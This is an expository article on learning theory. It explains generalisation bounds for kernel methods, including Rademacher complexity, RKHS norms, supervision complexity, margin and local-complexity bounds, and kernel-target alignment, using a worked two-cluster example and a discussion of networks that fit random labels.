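# Data-dependent generalisation bounds for kernel methods and what they explain about neural networks

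## Generalisation bounds and kernels: the background

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on the data it learned from. The oldest bounds date from around 1970 and depend only on the set of models that the learning algorithm searches. Data-dependent bounds also use the training set itself, so they can be much lower when the data are easy.

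Kernel methods predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs. Their generalisation bounds can be calculated explicitly from the similarities between the training inputs and, in later versions, from the labels as well. Since 2018 theorists have applied the same formulas to neural networks, because very wide networks behave much like kernel methods during training. Researchers still disagree about how much the formulas explain about neural networks.

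### Training loss, expected loss and the gap between them

Suppose a learner has n training examples, each an input x with a label y, drawn independently from one distribution. A loss function scores each prediction. For classification the simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The training loss L̂(f) of a prediction function f is its average loss on the n examples. The expected loss L(f) is its average loss over the whole distribution. Users of the model care about the expected loss but can't compute it because the distribution is unknown. The generalisation gap is L(f) − L̂(f).

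If someone picks f before looking at the data, the gap is easy to control. The n losses are then independent draws whose mean is exactly L(f), and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random quantities, limits how far the average can stray. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.039, so if the error rate on the sample is 10%, the true error rate is below 14% with 95% confidence.

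Learning breaks the premise, because a learning algorithm picks f after seeing the data, based on how well f does on them. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. Any poor archer has a small chance of hitting the bullseye, so with enough poor archers, one of them probably will. Similarly, a prediction rule that guesses at random has about one chance in a thousand of getting ten yes-or-no labels all correct. If 1,024 such rules guess independently, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 63%. That rule has a training loss of 0 but an expected loss of 0.5.

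Hoeffding's inequality is still true of each rule separately. It fails for the winner, because the identity of the winner depends on the sample. The usual remedy is to bound the gap for every function the algorithm could have picked, all at once. If F is the class of candidates and f̂ the one that training selects, then

L(f̂) ≤ L̂(f̂) + sup over f in F of [ L(f) − L̂(f) ],

where "sup" means the largest value over the class. The inequality is trivial, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, remark, since f̂ is itself a member of F. All the work lies in showing that the last term is small. A guarantee that it is small goes by the name of uniform convergence.

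For a finite class F, the proof takes one more step. The probability that the sample is misleading for at least one function is at most the sum of the probabilities for each function. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, shows that the resulting margin, √((ln|F| + ln(1/δ))/2n), depends on the logarithm of the number of functions rather than the number itself. At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, searching a million functions instead of testing one raises the margin from 0.039 to 0.092, a surprisingly small increase.

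The penalty does grow with the size of the class, though, and this creates a trade-off that recurred in learning theory for decades. A class that is too small may contain no good function. If the class is too large, the bound is vacuous, meaning it only guarantees an error rate below some number that is 1 or more, which was true before anyone collected data. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) calls such a bound "tautological".

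### Rademacher complexity

Counting functions doesn't work for the infinite classes that matter in practice. It is also the wrong measure, because, as Seldin points out, similar rules tend to do well by chance on the same samples, so a thousand near-copies of one rule add hardly any risk of overfitting. That risk depends on how varied the behaviour of the class is on the data.

Rademacher complexity measures this by asking how well the class can match pure noise. Let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. The empirical Rademacher complexity of F on the training inputs is

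R̂(F) = E over σ of [ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

For each draw of the signs, we measure how well the best-matching function in F agrees with them, then average over the draws.

The Rademacher complexity of a class of two functions on two points can be computed by hand. Let f₁ take the values (+1, +1) on the points x₁ and x₂, and let f₂ take the values (+1, −1). The two random signs have four equally likely outcomes.

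| Signs (σ₁, σ₂) | Agreement of f₁ | Agreement of f₂ | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (+, −) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (−, +) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (−, −) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 2/4, so R̂ = 0.5. A class that contains only f₁ has complexity 0, because its agreements 1, 0, 0 and −1 average to 0. A class with all four sign patterns can match every draw perfectly, so it has complexity 1, the maximum for functions with values ±1.

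Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, explain the link to generalisation through a thought experiment. They split the sample at random into two halves and compare a function's average loss on one half with its average loss on the other. The difference is (2/n) Σᵢ σᵢ × (loss on example i), where the sign σᵢ records which half example i went into, and it gives a rough estimate of the generalisation gap. Taking the worst function in the class gives, up to constants, the Rademacher complexity of the losses.

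The exact theorem is as follows. Let G be the class of loss functions, one for each f in F, with values between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + 2R̂(G) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

The proof starts from the largest gap between expected and training loss over the class. Replacing one training example changes this gap by at most 1/n, so it is close to its average with high probability by McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's. To bound the average, one replaces the unknown expected loss with the average loss on a second, hypothetical sample of n fresh examples. The gap is now between average losses on two samples from the same distribution. Swapping their i-th examples flips the sign of the i-th difference but changes nothing on average, so one may multiply each difference by a random sign. Separating the two samples again leaves two copies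 of the Rademacher complexity, which gives the factor 2. Replacing the complexity averaged over samples with its empirical version, which one can in principle compute from the training data, makes the final term somewhat larger. At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, that term alone is 0.13.

The theorem concerns losses, but the functions of interest are predictors. By Talagrand's contraction lemma, if the loss changes at most G₀ times as fast as the prediction, the complexity of the losses is at most G₀ times that of the predictors. So it is enough to know R̂ for the class of predictors.

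### Kernels and the RKHS norm

A kernel k(x, x′) is a symmetric function that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), where σ is now a fixed width rather than a random sign. Its value is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel matrix K is the n by n table of values k(xᵢ, xⱼ) on the training inputs. A kernel is valid if K never has a negative eigenvalue, whatever the inputs.

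Kernel methods predict with weighted sums of similarities,

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x).

These sums, for all choices of points and weights, together with their limits, make up a space of functions called the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. Each function in it has a size, the RKHS norm, and for a weighted sum over the training inputs its square is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = αᵀKα.

For smooth kernels, a function with a small norm is smooth. *Make the most of what you have* (2025), a thesis on matrix computations, gives the example of a kernel on the interval from 0 to 1 for which ‖f‖² is the integral of f² plus the integral of the squared slope, so steep functions have large norms.

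The general reason is the property that gives the space its name. The value f(x) equals the inner product of f with the function k(·, x), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then yields

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √( k(x,x) + k(x′,x′) − 2k(x,x′) ).

If a kernel gives two inputs a similarity of 1 to themselves and 0.8 to each other, the distance between them in feature space is √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8) = √0.4, or about 0.63. A function in the kernel's space that equals +1 at one input and −1 at the other must therefore have a norm of at least 2/0.63, about 3.2, and a squared norm of at least 10. The required norm grows as the inputs become more similar.

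Restricting the RKHS to functions with ‖f‖ ≤ B, where B is the norm budget, gives a class with finite complexity. This complexity is at most B times a quantity that depends only on the diagonal of K, even when the RKHS has infinitely many dimensions.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that Rademacher complexity does not imply that smooth functions are easy to learn and rough ones hard. Adding one fixed function g to every member of a class changes each member's agreement with the random signs by the same amount, (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(xᵢ), which averages to zero over the signs. In the two-function example above, f₁ + g and f₂ + g therefore still have complexity 0.5, however rough g is. Likewise, a ball of radius B around a rapidly oscillating function has the same complexity as a ball of radius B around zero. The bound depends on how spread out the class is, and the preference for smooth functions comes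 from the choice to centre the ball at zero. That choice helps only if the function to be learned lies near zero in this norm, which is an assumption about the world that cannot be derived mathematically.

### The smallest function that fits the data

Suppose the learner wants to fit every training target exactly, which is called interpolation. If K is invertible this is always possible. The weights α must satisfy Kα = y, where y is the vector of targets, so

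α = K⁻¹y.

Many other functions in the RKHS also fit the data, but this one has the smallest norm. Any rival has the form f + h, where h is zero at every training input. By the reproducing property, the inner product of h with each k(·, xᵢ) is h(xᵢ) = 0, so h is orthogonal to f, and ‖f + h‖² = ‖f‖² + ‖h‖². The rival is larger unless h vanishes. The function f is the minimum-norm interpolant, and its size follows in two lines:

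‖f‖² = αᵀKα = (K⁻¹y)ᵀ K (K⁻¹y)

= yᵀK⁻¹y.

*Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation* (Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues, 2023) named this number the supervision complexity of the targets. It depends only on the training inputs, the kernel and the targets, so one can compute it before any training.

Eigenvectors show what makes it large or small. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the eigenvectors of K, at right angles to each other and of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. Inverting K inverts the eigenvalues and leaves the eigenvectors alone, so

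yᵀK⁻¹y = Σᵢ (vᵢᵀy)² / λᵢ.

The term (vᵢᵀy)² is the part of the squared length of y that lies along vᵢ. For labels of ±1, these parts always add up to n, so supervision complexity depends on how that total is divided among the eigenvectors. A unit along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 400 adds 0.0025 to the complexity, while a unit along one with eigenvalue 0.2 adds 5. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues take similar values on many similar inputs, and those with small eigenvalues take contrasting values on similar inputs.

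### The two-cluster example

An artificial data set illustrates these quantities. It has n = 1,000 training points in two clusters of 500. Every point has similarity 1 with itself, 0.8 with every other point in its own cluster, and 0 with every point in the other cluster.

For each of the two clusters, the matrix K has one eigenvector that is constant on the cluster's 500 points and zero elsewhere. Its eigenvalue is the row sum 1 + 499 × 0.8 = 400.2. The other 998 eigenvectors have entries that sum to zero within each cluster, and their eigenvalue is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

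We label the points in three ways. The clean labels are +1 throughout one cluster and −1 throughout the other. The flipped labels are the clean labels with 25 reversed in each cluster, or 5% of the total. The random labels come from 1,000 tosses of a fair coin.

The clean label vector lies entirely in the span of the two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 400.2, so its supervision complexity is 1000/400.2 = 2.50. With 25 labels reversed in each cluster, the sum within a cluster drops from 500 to 475 − 25 = 450, and the squared length along that cluster's constant eigenvector is 450²/500 = 405. The two clusters together account for 810 of the total squared length of 1,000, and the other 190 lies in directions with eigenvalue 0.2, so the supervision complexity is 810/400.2 + 190/0.2, or 952. For labels chosen by coin toss, the squared length along each eigenvector is 1 on average, which gives an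 average supervision complexity of 2/400.2 + 998/0.2, about 4,990. More than 99 in 100 such draws give a value between 4,950 and 5,000, the maximum for any labelling.

| Labels | Squared length in the two large directions | In the 998 small ones | yᵀK⁻¹y | Norm of the interpolant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,000 | 0 | 2.50 | 1.6 |
| 25 flipped per cluster | 810 | 190 | 952 | 30.9 |
| Random (average) | 2 | 998 | 4,990 | about 71 |

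Reversing one label in twenty multiplies the squared norm of the interpolant by 380, and nearly all of the new squared norm comes from fitting the wrong labels. Functions in this RKHS consist of a constant level on each cluster plus spikes at single points. A level of height c adds c²/0.8 to the squared norm, and a spike of height h adds h²/0.2. With the flipped labels, the levels settle at about +0.9 and −0.9, which adds only 2. Each of the 50 wrong labels then needs a spike of height 1.9 in the opposite direction, which adds about 18 per label and 902 in total. The 950 correct points need spikes of 0.1 to get from 0.9 to 1, and these add the remaining 48.

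Supervision complexity distinguishes the three label vectors only because some points have nonzero similarity to each other. If every point had similarity 0 with every other, K would be the identity matrix and each label vector would have a supervision complexity of exactly 1,000.

Real data share some of the structure of the example. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) took pairs of classes from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small photographs). They projected the labels onto the eigenvectors of a kernel matrix derived from a two-layer network. The true labels aligned with the top eigenvectors far better than random labels did.

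### Why overparameterised models made the matter urgent

Classical practice was to enlarge the function class until the gain in fit no longer made up for the growth of the capacity term. This advice never suited neural networks well. Belkin recalls that the statistician Leo Breiman asked in 1995, "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?"

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained an image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. It classified every training image correctly, and its test error was 14% without explicit regularisation, the usual precaution against overfitting, and 11% with it. The same networks could also fit random labels, so the researchers expected the Rademacher complexity of the class to be close to 1. In a two-class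 task with predictions of ±1, the 0-or-1 loss changes half as fast as the prediction, so the losses have a complexity of about 1/2. The theorem above then gives an upper limit of about 1 on the error rate, which is vacuous because an error rate can never exceed 1. According to *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026), bounds of this kind remain vacuous at practical scale, whether they use Rademacher complexity, the norms of the weights or other measures of capacity.

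Kernel methods are useful for studying this problem because, like large networks, they can fit arbitrary labels. A kernel method has one adjustable weight per training example, so when K is invertible it can match every possible labelling, including all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings of the two-cluster example. The unrestricted class therefore gives no useful bound, like the class of all large networks. But kernels have exact formulas for the function that training selects and for its norm, so we can calculate how much restricting the norm improves the bound for a given set of labels.

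## Bounds computed from the kernel matrix, 2001 to 2005

The classical measure of the complexity of a class of classifiers is its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, state the standard result that, with high probability over n training examples, every classifier in a class of VC dimension d has an error rate at most about c√(d/n) above its training error, for some constant c. This penalty is the same for every sample of size n, whether the sample is easy or hard to classify.

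The VC-dimension penalty is infinite for kernel methods such as those using a Gaussian kernel, which can fit every labelling of any number of distinct points. Limiting the norm does not help, because the VC dimension depends only on the signs of the predictions, and dividing a function by 1,000 shrinks its norm without changing any sign.

Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers*, met the same obstacle in neural networks and in boosting, which adds up the votes of many simple classifiers. Boosted classifiers often put most training points well on the correct side of the boundary, so the paper bounds the error through the size of the predictions, using Rademacher complexity to measure the class.

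Bartlett and Mendelson proved that Rademacher bounds are never much worse than VC bounds and can be considerably better, because they depend on how the function class behaves on the training inputs. They also showed that a single draw of random signs is enough to estimate the complexity. With 1,000 examples and predictions between −1 and 1, the estimate is within 0.09 of the true value with 95% confidence. Computing it requires finding the function in the class that best matches the signs, which is a hard optimisation problem for most interesting classes, but for a norm ball in an RKHS the best function has a formula.

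### The trace bound

Let F be the set of functions in the RKHS with norm at most B. By the reproducing property, f(xᵢ) is the inner product of f with k(·, xᵢ), so the agreement of f with the signs is itself an inner product:

(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) = (1/n) ⟨f, g⟩, where g = Σᵢ σᵢ k(·, xᵢ).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ⟨f, g⟩ ≤ ‖f‖ ‖g‖, with equality when f points in the same direction as g. The best match in the ball is therefore g itself, rescaled to norm B, and its agreement is (B/n)‖g‖. Since g is a weighted sum of similarities with weights σᵢ, its squared norm is σᵀKσ. Averaging over the signs gives

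R̂(F) = (B/n) E √(σᵀKσ).

Every step so far is an equality. The next step is Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. The average of σᵀKσ is easy to find. Two different signs agree as often as they disagree, so σᵢσⱼ averages to 0 when i ≠ j, while σᵢ² is always 1. Only the diagonal of K survives, and its sum is the trace:

R̂(F) ≤ (B/n) √(E σᵀKσ) = B√(tr K)/n.

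Jensen's inequality loosens the bound only slightly. In the two-cluster example, σᵀKσ equals 200 + 0.8(S₁² + S₂²), where S₁ and S₂ are the sums of the signs in the two clusters. The square root of its average is √1,000 ≈ 31.6, while the average of its square root is about 29.6. For any kernel, the loss is at most a factor of √2, by the Khinchine–Kahane inequality. The trace bound is therefore close to the true complexity of the norm ball, and a sharper calculation for the same ball cannot improve it much.

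Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues proved the general Rademacher bound in Lean, a language in which software verifies each step of a proof. Their paper, *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025), which they presented at a 2026 conference on interactive theorem proving, also verifies a special case of the trace bound. For linear predictors with weights of length at most W and inputs of length at most X, the complexity is at most XW/√n.

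The largest value over an uncountable class of functions need not have a well-defined probability distribution, a problem that textbooks usually pass over but the formal proof exposed. Sonoda and colleagues stated conditions under which a countable subset of the class gives the same largest value, which removes the problem without changing the numbers in the bound.

### The margin theorem

The contraction lemma bounds the complexity of the losses in terms of the complexity of the predictors, but it needs a loss that changes gradually. The 0-or-1 loss jumps as the prediction crosses zero, so the bounds use a slightly larger loss that has no jump. The margin of f on an example is y f(x), which is positive when the prediction has the right sign. For a width γ > 0, the margin loss φ is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, 0 when it exceeds γ, and falls linearly from 1 to 0 in between. Its slope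 is at most 1/γ, so the complexity of the losses is at most 1/γ times that of the predictors.

Fix B and γ before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f with ‖f‖ ≤ B then satisfies

P(y f(x) ≤ 0) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ φ(yᵢ f(xᵢ)) + 2B√(tr K)/(γn) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

The left side is the error rate on new data, and the first term on the right is the average margin loss on the training data. Bartlett and Mendelson proved this bound with larger constants. Their norm term has a 4 in place of the 2 because they defined complexity with an absolute value, which doubles the factor from the contraction step. Their last term is also larger. At n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and γ = 1, it is 0.42, compared with 0.13 in the version above.

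The norm term depends on B and γ only through the ratio B/γ. Doubling a function doubles its norm and all its margins without changing its classifications. Koltchinskii and Panchenko showed that the factor 1/γ is necessary in general by constructing a class of functions for which the bound fails, with probability approaching 1, if 1/γ is replaced by anything that grows more slowly.

The theorem gives a rationale for the support vector machine, the best-known kernel classifier. Its soft-margin form minimises the squared norm of f plus a multiple of the total amount by which training margins fall short of 1. A smaller norm lowers the second term of the bound, and smaller shortfalls lower the first.

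### What a fixed budget leaves out

With B fixed, the complexity term depends on the training inputs only through the trace of K. For a Gaussian kernel, or any other kernel with k(x, x) = 1, the trace is n and the term is 2B/(γ√n) for every data set, so the bound depends on the data only through the training loss.

A kernel can assign similarity 1 to each input with itself and 0 to every pair of distinct inputs, which makes K the identity matrix. A function built from this kernel predicts 0 at every new input, whatever the training labels were. Yet its complexity term is the same as in the two-cluster example, where one labelled point gives a lot of information about 499 others.

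The two kernels differ in how well a function with a small norm can fit the data. In the two-cluster example, the interpolant of the clean labels has norm B = 1.58 and fits every point with margin 1. With the identity matrix, a function of the same norm that has an equal margin on all 1,000 points reaches only 0.05 on each, so its average margin loss at γ = 1 is 0.95.

Labels enter in the same indirect way. The complexity term is the same for clean labels and random ones, and Harutyunyan and colleagues object that a constant budget therefore cannot reflect how difficult the targets are. For the labels to affect the complexity term, the budget must depend on them.

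### Choosing the budget after training

The theorem holds only for a B fixed before seeing the sample, so the norm of the learned function f̂, measured after training, cannot be used for B. For the same reason, Hoeffding's inequality does not cover a rule chosen by its training score. For each value of B, the bound fails on some samples, and these samples can differ from one value to another. Choosing B after seeing the sample may therefore select a value for which the bound fails on that sample.

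A union bound, which adds up failure probabilities as for a finite class of functions, fixes the argument. Before seeing the data, we choose a list of M budgets and apply the theorem to each with failure probability δ/M. All M statements then hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so after training we can use the smallest budget on the list that is at least ‖f̂‖.

The list can be short if each budget is twice the one before. With n = 1,000, γ = 1 and k(x, x) = 1, the budgets 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are enough, because at B = 16 the norm term exceeds 1 and the bound is vacuous. Dividing δ = 0.05 among the five budgets leaves 0.01 for each, which raises the last term of the bound from 0.13 to 0.15. For any norm above 1, rounding up to the next budget at most doubles the norm term. The length of the list grows only like the logarithm of n, and the bound depends on that length only through its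 logarithm.

Koltchinskii and Panchenko applied this device to the margin γ, using the values 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This has the same effect as a grid over B because the bound depends only on B/γ. Their extra term is √(ln log₂(2/γ)/n). At n = 1,000 it is 0.026 for a margin of one half and 0.055 for a margin of one in a million. A grid over B allows the bound to use the norm of the minimum-norm interpolant, and therefore the supervision complexity. Harutyunyan and colleagues used the device for this purpose in 2023.

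### The two-cluster example

In the two-cluster example tr K = 1,000, so B√(tr K)/n is the norm divided by 31.6. It equals 0.05 for the interpolant of the clean labels, 0.98 for the flipped labels and 2.23 for the random labels. All three interpolants fit every label with margin exactly 1, so their margin loss at γ = 1 is zero.

The table also includes a simpler function for the two noisy cases. It equals the majority label, +1 or −1, on each cluster, and its norm is 1.6. The bound in the last column is the margin loss plus twice the complexity plus 0.13.

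| Labels | Function | Norm | B√(tr K)/n | Training margin loss | Bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Interpolant | 1.6 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 25 flipped per cluster | Interpolant | 30.9 | 0.98 | 0 | 2.08 |
| Random | Interpolant | 71 | 2.23 | 0 | 4.60 |
| 25 flipped per cluster | Majority of each cluster | 1.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Random | Majority of each cluster | 1.6 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.71 |

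These figures are calculated as if each norm were a budget fixed in advance. Using the grid of five budgets instead raises the bound for the clean labels from 0.23 to 0.28.

For the clean labels, the theorem guarantees that at least three in four new points will be classified correctly, which is weak for such an easy problem but not vacuous. For random labels, the majority function has a bound of 0.71 and a true error rate of 0.5, so the bound correctly gives no evidence of learning.

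The majority function makes 50 mistakes on the training set, one for each flipped label, and has a bound of 0.28. The interpolant makes no mistakes, but its bound is vacuous. Choosing the function with the lower bound therefore means ignoring the flipped labels. The theorem does not prove that fitting them does any harm, since an upper bound above 1 is compatible with any error rate.

Sharper margin bounds don't give a useful guarantee for the interpolant either. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) completed a line of work that began in 1999, when Peter Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor proved the first such bounds. It shows that if every training point has margin above γ, the error rate is at most a constant times q ln(e/q), plus a small term for the failure probability, where q = ‖f‖²/(γ²n) is the square of the complexity term in the table.

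For the clean labels, q is 0.0025 and q ln(e/q) is 0.017, far below the 0.05 in the table. For the flipped labels, q is 0.95 and q ln(e/q) is about 1.0, before the unspecified constant. An earlier lower bound by Allan Grønlund and colleagues matches this formula up to constants, showing that over almost the whole range of margins there are distributions on which a classifier with that margin does as badly as the formula allows. A better guarantee for the flipped-label interpolant would therefore have to use more than its margin and the sample size.

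### Kernel-target alignment

Other researchers compared the kernel matrix with the labels directly. In 2001 Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, started from the observation that the ideal kernel for a classification task would be k(x, x′) = y(x) y(x′), which is +1 for inputs of the same class and −1 otherwise. Its matrix is yyᵀ. They defined the alignment of a kernel with the labels as the cosine of the angle between K and yyᵀ, treating each matrix as a long vector:

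A = yᵀKy / (n‖K‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. The maximum is 1.

Alignment multiplies the squared component of y along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, whereas supervision complexity divides by it. The two measures therefore respond very differently to a few wrong labels. In the two-cluster example, alignment is 0.71 for the clean labels, 0.57 when one label in twenty is flipped, and about 0.002 on average for random labels. The flips lower alignment by only a fifth because directions with small eigenvalues contribute little to it, even though they greatly increase the norm needed to interpolate the labels.

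Cristianini and colleagues proved that the alignment on a sample is close to its expected value with high probability. They also studied a classifier that labels a new input by a vote of all possible examples, weighted by their similarity to it, and proved that its error rate is at most 1 − A, apart from small sampling terms. For the clean labels, this guarantees an error rate below about 0.29. The guarantee does not apply to the interpolant, which is a different classifier.

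They also used alignment to tune kernels, reweighting the eigenvectors of K to fit the labelled part of a data set. On breast cancer data with half the points labelled, alignment rose from 0.075 to 0.242 on the labelled points and from 0.084 to 0.181 on the unlabelled points. With only a fifth labelled, it rose to 0.273 on the labelled points but fell from 0.081 to 0.034 on the unlabelled ones. Choosing a kernel using the labels is another choice made after seeing the data, and the paper's theory covers only a choice from a finite list of kernels.

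The clean labels reach an alignment of only 0.71 because K has two equally large eigenvalues and the ideal matrix has one. Both clusters take the same value in the second large direction of K, so it does not help tell them apart. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) used a version of alignment that first subtracts the average from the features, which removes that direction. In the two-cluster example, centring raises the alignment of the clean labels from 0.71 to almost exactly 1. The paper also gives algorithms for combining kernels, several of which consistently beat a plain average of the kernels in its experiments.

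### Local Rademacher complexity

The trace bound also improves slowly with more data. For a fixed ball and a fixed kernel it shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, attribute this rate to measuring the complexity of the whole class. A learning algorithm tends to pick functions with small error, so the complexity of the functions with large error should not count.

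Their remedy applies to losses such as the squared loss on a bounded, convex class of functions. For these losses, a function whose expected loss is close to the lowest in the class also makes predictions close to those of the best function. The difference between the two functions' losses is then small on most examples, and its average fluctuates less from sample to sample. It is therefore enough to measure the complexity in a small neighbourhood of the best function.

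For kernels the calculation is explicit. Take the unit ball of the RKHS (B = 1) and keep only the functions whose average squared value on the training inputs is at most r. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of K/n. The complexity of the restricted class is at most

ψ(r) = √( (2/n) Σⱼ min(r, λⱼ) ).

The minimum arises because two limits apply along each eigenvector. The norm constraint limits a function's average squared value in direction j to λⱼ, and the restriction limits it to r. If r is larger than every eigenvalue, the restriction has no effect and the sum is the trace of K/n, which gives the trace bound up to a factor of √2. As r shrinks, each eigenvalue larger than r contributes only r to the sum.

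An iterative procedure finds the right r. The complexity of the whole class gives a first bound on how far the learned function lies from the best one. Recomputing the complexity without the functions beyond that bound gives a new bound, and repeating this step converges to the fixed point r*, where ψ(r*) = r*. Up to constants and a term of order 1/n, r* bounds the excess loss, which is the expected loss of the learned function minus that of the best function in the ball.

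How much this helps depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall. Kernels for which the eigenvalues of K/n add up to 1 all have the same trace bound. In the first example, each eigenvalue is half the one before, starting with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With n = 1,000, the whole class has ψ = 0.0447. Restricting the class to r = 0.0447 gives ψ = 0.0220. Repeating the step gives 0.0168, then 0.0152, and the values converge to r* = 0.0142.

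The second kernel has 1,000 eigenvalues, all equal to 0.001. Every function in the unit ball therefore has an average squared value of at most 0.001 on the training inputs. Restricting that average to at most r = 0.0447 excludes no functions, so the sequence stays at 0.0447. A third kernel, whose jth eigenvalue is 1/(j(j+1)), lies between the first two.

| Eigenvalues of K/n | r* at n = 1,000 | r* at n = 1,000,000 |
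|---|---|---|
| Fast decay: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 0.0142 | 0.000032 |
| Slow decay: 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, … | 0.0239 | 0.00025 |
| No decay: all equal to 1/n | 0.0447 | 0.0014 |

When the amount of data grows a thousandfold, r* falls by a factor of about 450 for the kernel with fast eigenvalue decay, about 95 for slow decay and 32 for no decay. Bartlett and colleagues show in general that the rate is never worse than 1/√n and reaches (log n)/n when the eigenvalues fall exponentially.

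A few large eigenvalues aren't enough for a fast rate. After division by n, the matrix of the two-cluster example has two eigenvalues of 0.4 and 998 tiny ones that together make up the remaining fifth of the trace. Its r* at n = 1,000 is 0.022, half the value for the whole class. If the clusters grew and the similarities stayed the same, that fifth would be spread over more and more eigenvalues, and r* would still fall only as 1/√n.

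The improvement is in the rate. The constants in the theorems are large. The main data-dependent result multiplies r* by 705, so with a thousand examples the guarantee is vacuous even for the kernel with fast decay. Bartlett and colleagues say they have no reason to think these constants are the best possible.

The labels do not affect r*, which depends only on the eigenvalues and the radius of the ball. Flipping 50 labels in the two-cluster example therefore leaves r* unchanged if the radius is fixed. But the ball needs a radius of 30.9 instead of 1.6 to contain the interpolant of the flipped labels. The larger radius multiplies every eigenvalue in the formula by about 380 and raises r* from 0.034 to 0.62, before the large constants are included.

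## Kernel machines that fit noise and still predict well, 2016 to 2018

Experiments published between 2016 and 2018 showed that neural networks, and then kernel methods, can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well. The margin bound is vacuous for a function that exactly fits training data in which 5% of the labels are wrong. This had long seemed a sensible warning, because statistics textbooks taught that a model with no training error would usually predict badly.

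### Networks that fit random labels

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues trained the same networks with the same settings on two versions of an image data set, one with the original labels and one with every label replaced by a random one. The random labels had no relationship to the images, so the researchers expected training on them to fail or slow down badly.

In "Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" (2016), a 1.6-million-parameter classifier fitted random labels on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. It classified 9.78% of the test images correctly, where guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without retuning. With two standard forms of regularisation, it still fitted 91.18%. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training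 on the true labels.

The networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and started to fit them sooner than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes arbitrary labels easier to fit, as it does for kernels.

In a further experiment, they randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels towards 90%, the error rate of guessing. The networks therefore memorised the wrong labels while still learning from the right ones.

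*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why classical theory can't be defended by assuming that training reaches only a small part of what a network can express. If the reachable functions formed a simple class, the training error on random labels would have to be high, like the test error, but it was zero. The 2021 republication of the paper, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, calls the size of the reachable part the effective capacity.

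On CIFAR-10, the generalisation gap was about 0.9 with random labels and 0.14 with the true labels. A bound that depends only on the class of functions, the inputs and n has the same value for both sets of labels, so it must be at least about 0.9 for the true labels too. Bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's output can change when one example changes, fail in the same way because uniform stability doesn't depend on the labels either.

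*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 retrospective on the forum LessWrong, describes researchers in early 2016 as cautiously optimistic about finding a sense in which trained networks are simple. It attributes the end of that optimism to the random-label result more than to any other paper.

The result did not rule out every bound, because Zhang and colleagues considered only fixed classes of functions, as Bartlett and Long (2020) point out in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*. A margin bound whose norm limit depends on the trained function can differ between the two cases, as it does in the two-cluster example. Belkin also notes that data-dependent bounds can be informative for an interpolating function if the labels contain little noise. A model that fits noisy labels and still predicts well is a harder test for these bounds.

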